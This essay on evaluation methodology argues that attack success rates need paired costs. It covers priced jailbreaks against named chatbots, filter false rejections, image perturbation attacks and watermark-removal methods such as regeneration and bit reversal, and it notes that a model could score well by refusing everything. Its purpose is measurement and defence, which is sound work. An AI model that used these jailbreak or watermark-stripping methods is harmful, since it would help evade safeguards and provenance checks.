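A success rate needs a paired cost only when that cost could have differed between the things compared. A researcher who compares two jailbreaks on the same chatbot, with the same filter at the same threshold, needs to report the number of attempts, because one jailbreak may have had more of them. She doesn't need to report false rejections, because the filter refuses the same harmless requests whichever jailbreak she tries. A developer who compares two filters against a fixed list of prompts needs to report false rejections, which may differ between the filters, but not the number of attempts, which is the same for both.

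This also rules out some irrelevant costs. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot has no third party to deceive, so it doesn't matter if the prompt looks like gibberish, unless the company uses a filter or a person to look for odd text. The attacker does spend time and money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the price of a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rather than measuring the attacker's success on a fixed budget.

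| Model | Estimated price of a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | under $300, and $24 in its weakest subject |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found below $14,000 |

A price like this is easier to act on than a percentage, but it depends on the testers' ingenuity. Someone with a better idea might break the last two models for less. The systems compared also come from different companies, so they may differ in what they refuse. A company could raise the price by making its model refuse every question about chemistry, and readers would need the refusal rate to rule that out.

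### Telling an improvement from a purchase

Readers can sometimes tell without a measurement that a defense lowered the attack success rate without making the system worse for honest users. If a developer deletes a forgotten test password that switched off the chatbot's filter, the attack that used it stops working and no honest user loses anything, so an explanation is enough. But nobody can work out the side effects of a trained filter or a retrained model from a description, so the developer has to measure them.

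A stated limit on a cost can also replace a measurement of it. If every filter entered in a benchmark must refuse fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, readers can compare attack success rates directly, without knowing that one filter refused 0.06% and another 0.08%.

The cost has to be measured at the same settings as the success rate. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report the ASR at a strict threshold and the refusal rate at a lax one, even though no single system had achieved both. Pairing the Constitutional Classifiers prototype's results against attackers with a later version's refusal rate would have the same problem.

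A missing cost matters most when the success rate makes the reporter's own work look good. A filter that lets through 90% of attacks is poor whatever its false rejection rate, but one that lets through 1% may be good or may simply reject too many legitimate requests. Similarly, a low ASR despite a large budget is enough to show that a new attack is weak, while a high ASR could come from either a clever method or a large budget. It is therefore too strong to call an unpaired rate uninterpretable. A 90% ASR against a product on sale is a problem for its owner even if the report omits the false rejection rate.

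### Attackers who don't need small changes

For attacks on images, researchers most often report the perturbation budget as the cost. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers that used it and argue that it rarely measures anything a real attacker needs to keep small. They classify attackers by which inputs the attacker can submit. The last column of the table adds a suitable cost for each type.

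| What the attacker may submit | Example | Cost to report |
|---|---|---|
| A given image, changed undetectably | None found | How often people can tell it from the original |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match | Whether viewers still accept it |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise at a guarded entrance | How often guards become suspicious, with their false alarms |
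| Anything with a particular content or function | Spam, malware | Whether the advertisement or program still works |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone | Attempts, time and money |

The stickers on a stop sign show how a perceptibility test can measure the wrong thing. Passers-by can see the stickers but ignore them, because people often put stickers on signs. Researchers who asked people "do you notice anything on this sign?" would rate the attack as conspicuous, although being seen harms the attacker only when somebody cleans the sign or reports it. A better measure would be how long the stickers stay up. That measure would also separate the stickers from a bag over the sign, which defeats the camera completely but which a driver might well pull off.

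A long-lasting sticker that makes a driverless car's camera miss a road sign may do little harm, even if its ASR is high. Gilmer and colleagues note that designers must already make these cars cope without seeing a sign, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack signs they should have.

A blended passport photograph, or morph, has to get past a clerk, who compares it with the applicant at the counter and never sees the two portraits it came from. A similarity score between the morph and those portraits is therefore irrelevant. The clerk's approval is more a requirement than a cost, because the attacker can't get a passport without it and so can't trade it for a better match at the border. A tester should count a morph as successful only if clerks accept it and it then matches both people at the border gate. She should also show the clerks unaltered photographs, since a clerk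 who rejects every photograph would stop every morph.

Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a door watched by a camera and a guard. They expect an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic mask, which fools both, to patterned glasses, which fool only the camera. They also give cases in which a person checks the machine's work later. Someone might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a driver who is wrongly ticketed can contest the ticket, and a person will then look at the photograph. A cash machine might read a larger sum from an altered cheque, but a bank teller who compares the image with the payment will reverse it. Such an attack could have an ASR of 100% against the machine and still gain the attacker nothing.

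### Small changes as a controlled test

People who use small perturbation budgets can answer that they never meant to imitate a real attacker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the test as a toy problem. A small enough change to an image can't change the right answer, so a computer can score any number of altered images without asking a person what they show. Goodfellow's group hoped that a solution to this easy problem would help with harder ones.

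On this reading, the budget mainly guarantees that the correct label stays the same, and has little to do with the attacker's costs. Researchers still have to report it, as the cat-and-dog swap showed. The defence of the test is sound, since researchers can study a toy problem without claiming that it represents a real product, just as biologists can study fruit flies without claiming to study patients. But accepting this defence means giving up the first step of the argument for paired costs, because an ASR from a toy problem isn't evidence that any product is safer.

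Defences against small changes have mostly not carried over to other attacks, despite hopes that they would. The best ones are models trained directly on small changes, and they tend to resist little else. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was designed for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background, by as much as they liked, the digit stayed readable but the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and fooled it within six tries half the time.

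The usual objection to any fixed budget is that developers will tune their systems to it. Reporting success at several budgets helps only a little, because a model can be tuned to a range of small changes and still fail when somebody draws a line on the image. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing on kinds of change that the developer left out of training, but this works only until developers learn which kinds the testers use.

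### Removing a watermark

Some companies hide a signal, called a watermark, in the images their generators produce so that software can later recognise the images as machine-made. An attacker wants to remove the watermark and keep the picture. The attack's success rate needs to be reported with two costs, one on the attacker's side and one on the defender's.

For watermark detectors, the defender's cost is the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector flags as marked. A detector that flagged every image would withstand every removal attack, but it would also label every real photograph as AI-generated. The attacker's cost is lost image quality. An attacker can remove any watermark by blacking out the whole image, but this also destroys the picture.

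*WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for watermarks, measures both. It allows the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, which is still 1,000 in every million. It then tests 26 attacks at various strengths on three watermarks and combines eight automatic measures of image quality into one damage score. A score of 0.1 means mild damage, and only a tenth of attacked images score worse than 0.9. Of six earlier studies that *WAVES* reviews, five measured both image quality and watermark survival, but none examined the two together over a range of attack strengths.

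The table gives averages over the strengths tested. "Removed" means the detector no longer finds the watermark. In a regeneration attack, the attacker adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, which redraws the fine detail.

| Watermark | Attack | Removed | Damage | Rank among 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | Regeneration | 99.9% | 0.30 | joint 1st |
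| Stable Signature | Blurring | 100% | 1.20 | 5th |
| StegaStamp | Regeneration | 5.7% | 0.33 | joint 1st |
| StegaStamp | Rotation | 64.3% | 0.62 | 5th |
| StegaStamp | Blurring | 58.6% | 1.20 | 9th |

Blurring and regeneration remove the Stable Signature watermark at practically equal rates, but an attacker would choose regeneration because blurring ruins the image. A reader who saw the removal rates without the damage scores might wrongly conclude that anyone with a blur tool can strip the watermark and keep a usable image.

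The StegaStamp results show the danger of combining two costs into a single ranking. Regeneration ties for first although it removes fewer than 6% of the watermarks, because *WAVES* first ranks attacks by the damage they do at the point where the detector still finds 95% of the watermarks. Regeneration gets there with the least damage, but it doesn't bring detection down to 70% at any strength tested. Rotation, which ranks fifth, reaches 70% at a damage score of about 0.5, so anyone who wanted to remove a large share of StegaStamp watermarks would choose it instead.

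Defenses can degrade images too. *WAVES* finds StegaStamp the most robust of the three watermarks overall, but notes that it can leave visible marks on an image even without an attack. Training Stable Signature to survive blurring and rotation also made its images slightly worse. *Made to Measure* (2026) includes image quality in its test requirements. Each of its 7,321 test requests specifies which attacks a watermark must survive, how many false positives are acceptable, how good the marked image must look and how long the process may take. A watermark must meet all of these requirements to pass.

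*WAVES* sets the limit on false positives at 0.1%, while *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) and *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) both use 1%. This difference can decide whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose a watermark consists of 48 bits, and in an unmarked image each bit matches by chance half the time. To keep false positives below 1%, the detector must require at least 33 matching bits. To keep them below 0.1%, it must require at least 36. An attack that leaves 34 bits intact therefore fails at the 1% limit but succeeds at the 0.1% limit. So a researcher can make an attack look stronger by setting a stricter limit on false positives.

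*LiBRA* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the same attacked images counted as complete successes under one detection rule and complete failures under another. An attack can overshoot and reverse the watermark's bits instead of scrambling them. A detector that looks only for many matches then finds none and reports no watermark. But 48 mismatches out of 48 are just as unlikely by chance as 48 matches, so a detector that also flags very low match counts catches every image. In the 48-bit example, flagging images with 12 or fewer matches as well as those with 36 or more would raise the false positive rate from about 0.04% to 0.07%, still within the 0.1% limit. *LiBRA* recommends that researchers state the exact test the detector uses, and notes that its own comparison did not set the two rules to equal false positive rates.

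Newer removal methods seem to do more than trade quality for success. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) finds that ordinary edits reach high removal rates only by visibly spoiling the picture, while its own method keeps image quality high. It reports results for all seven watermarks it attacks at one fixed setting, rather than at the best setting for each. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, which removes a watermark by adding another, points out that one of the strongest attacks in *WAVES* needs the exact prompt that produced the image, which an attacker who finds a picture online won't have. Neither image quality nor false positives would reveal that cost.

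### Expense, secrecy and combined scores

Requiring a paired cost makes research more expensive, as Vassilev and colleagues concede about their own proposal to measure several attributes of a defence together. Human viewers, such as those in the SCOOTER study, are the most expensive part. The eight automatic measures in *WAVES* ranked the attacks in much the same order, but this doesn't show that people would rank them that way, so the measures can't fully replace human viewers.

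Many attacks produce inputs that no person will see, so they don't need a human study. When people will see the inputs, a tester can first use measures that don't require human participants, then run the human study only on attacks that score well. A researcher who can't afford even this smaller study can still report the size of the change without calling it "imperceptible".

Companies rarely disclose the thresholds their commercial systems use, and outside testers can't test a filter at other settings. They can still send harmless requests alongside their attacks and count the refusals. If the chatbot answers all of 1,000 independent harmless requests, the 95% upper bound on its false rejection rate for requests of that kind is about 0.3%. Testers should send the attacks and the harmless requests during the same period, because the company may change the threshold unannounced. It is also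 safer to send them from separate accounts, in case the system refuses more requests from users who have attacked it.

A single combined score would make reports shorter, but it can hide information, as StegaStamp's ranking shows. RIAPAR has the same weakness when one error matters more than the other. Separate limits, as in *Made to Measure*, prevent a good result on one measure from making up for a bad one elsewhere, but they treat a system that narrowly misses a limit the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. Publishing the separate figures avoids both problems and requires one more column.

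### What AI guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues write in their taxonomy that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. They ask for the joint measurement described earlier, and they also ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. In slides from 2025, Vassilev says that no system can maximise both accuracy and robustness at once, so organisations must decide which matters more for their purpose. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk.

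NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a more general draft guide in January 2026, with sections on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide covers automated tests of language models and agents, so it would seem to apply to a fixed set of jailbreaks that a program replays, but not to a team of people inventing new ones. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. A companion report from CAISI covers the margin of error in benchmark scores, using results from 22 language models. Better margins of error would help readers judge small differences between ASRs, but they don't measure what a developer gave up to get a low ASR.

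In August 2026 NIST also published a draft framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as helping organisations design their own evaluations in four stages instead of relying on one test for everybody. An organisation could use it to build a test that measures attack success and false rejections together, if it already knew it wanted to measure both.

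In July, the international network NAAIMES (2026) published a guide to good evaluation practice that leaves this subject out. The guide excludes red teaming, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The draft European standard prEN 18282 does cover adversarial examples.

The industry consortium MLCommons has gone furthest towards a standard report for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft benchmark that pairs each system's result under attack with its result without one:

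$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

The safe rate is the share of responses that don't break the benchmark's policy. For text, MLCommons measures this rate without an attack using 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested was as safe under attack as without one.

The baseline is useful to report because it separates what the jailbreak achieved from what the model would have answered anyway. But it doesn't measure what the developer spent.

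| System | Safe rate without attack | Safe rate under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 85% | 14 points |
| B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

System B has a smaller gap than system A only because it was already unsafe without the attack. Readers can see this because Goel and colleagues publish the grades with and without the attack as well as the gap. The third system gets a perfect result on all three figures because a refusal never breaks the policy. To tell it apart from a good chatbot, a tester would have to add harmless requests and report how many it answered.

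Goel and colleagues also want testers to keep records that an auditor could check, including the version of the judge, the attack settings and a log of every prompt and response. They suggest that a company decide before a release how large a gap it will accept for each type of harm. A company that adopts such a limit could also set one for refusals, since otherwise its engineers could close the gap by making the model refuse more.
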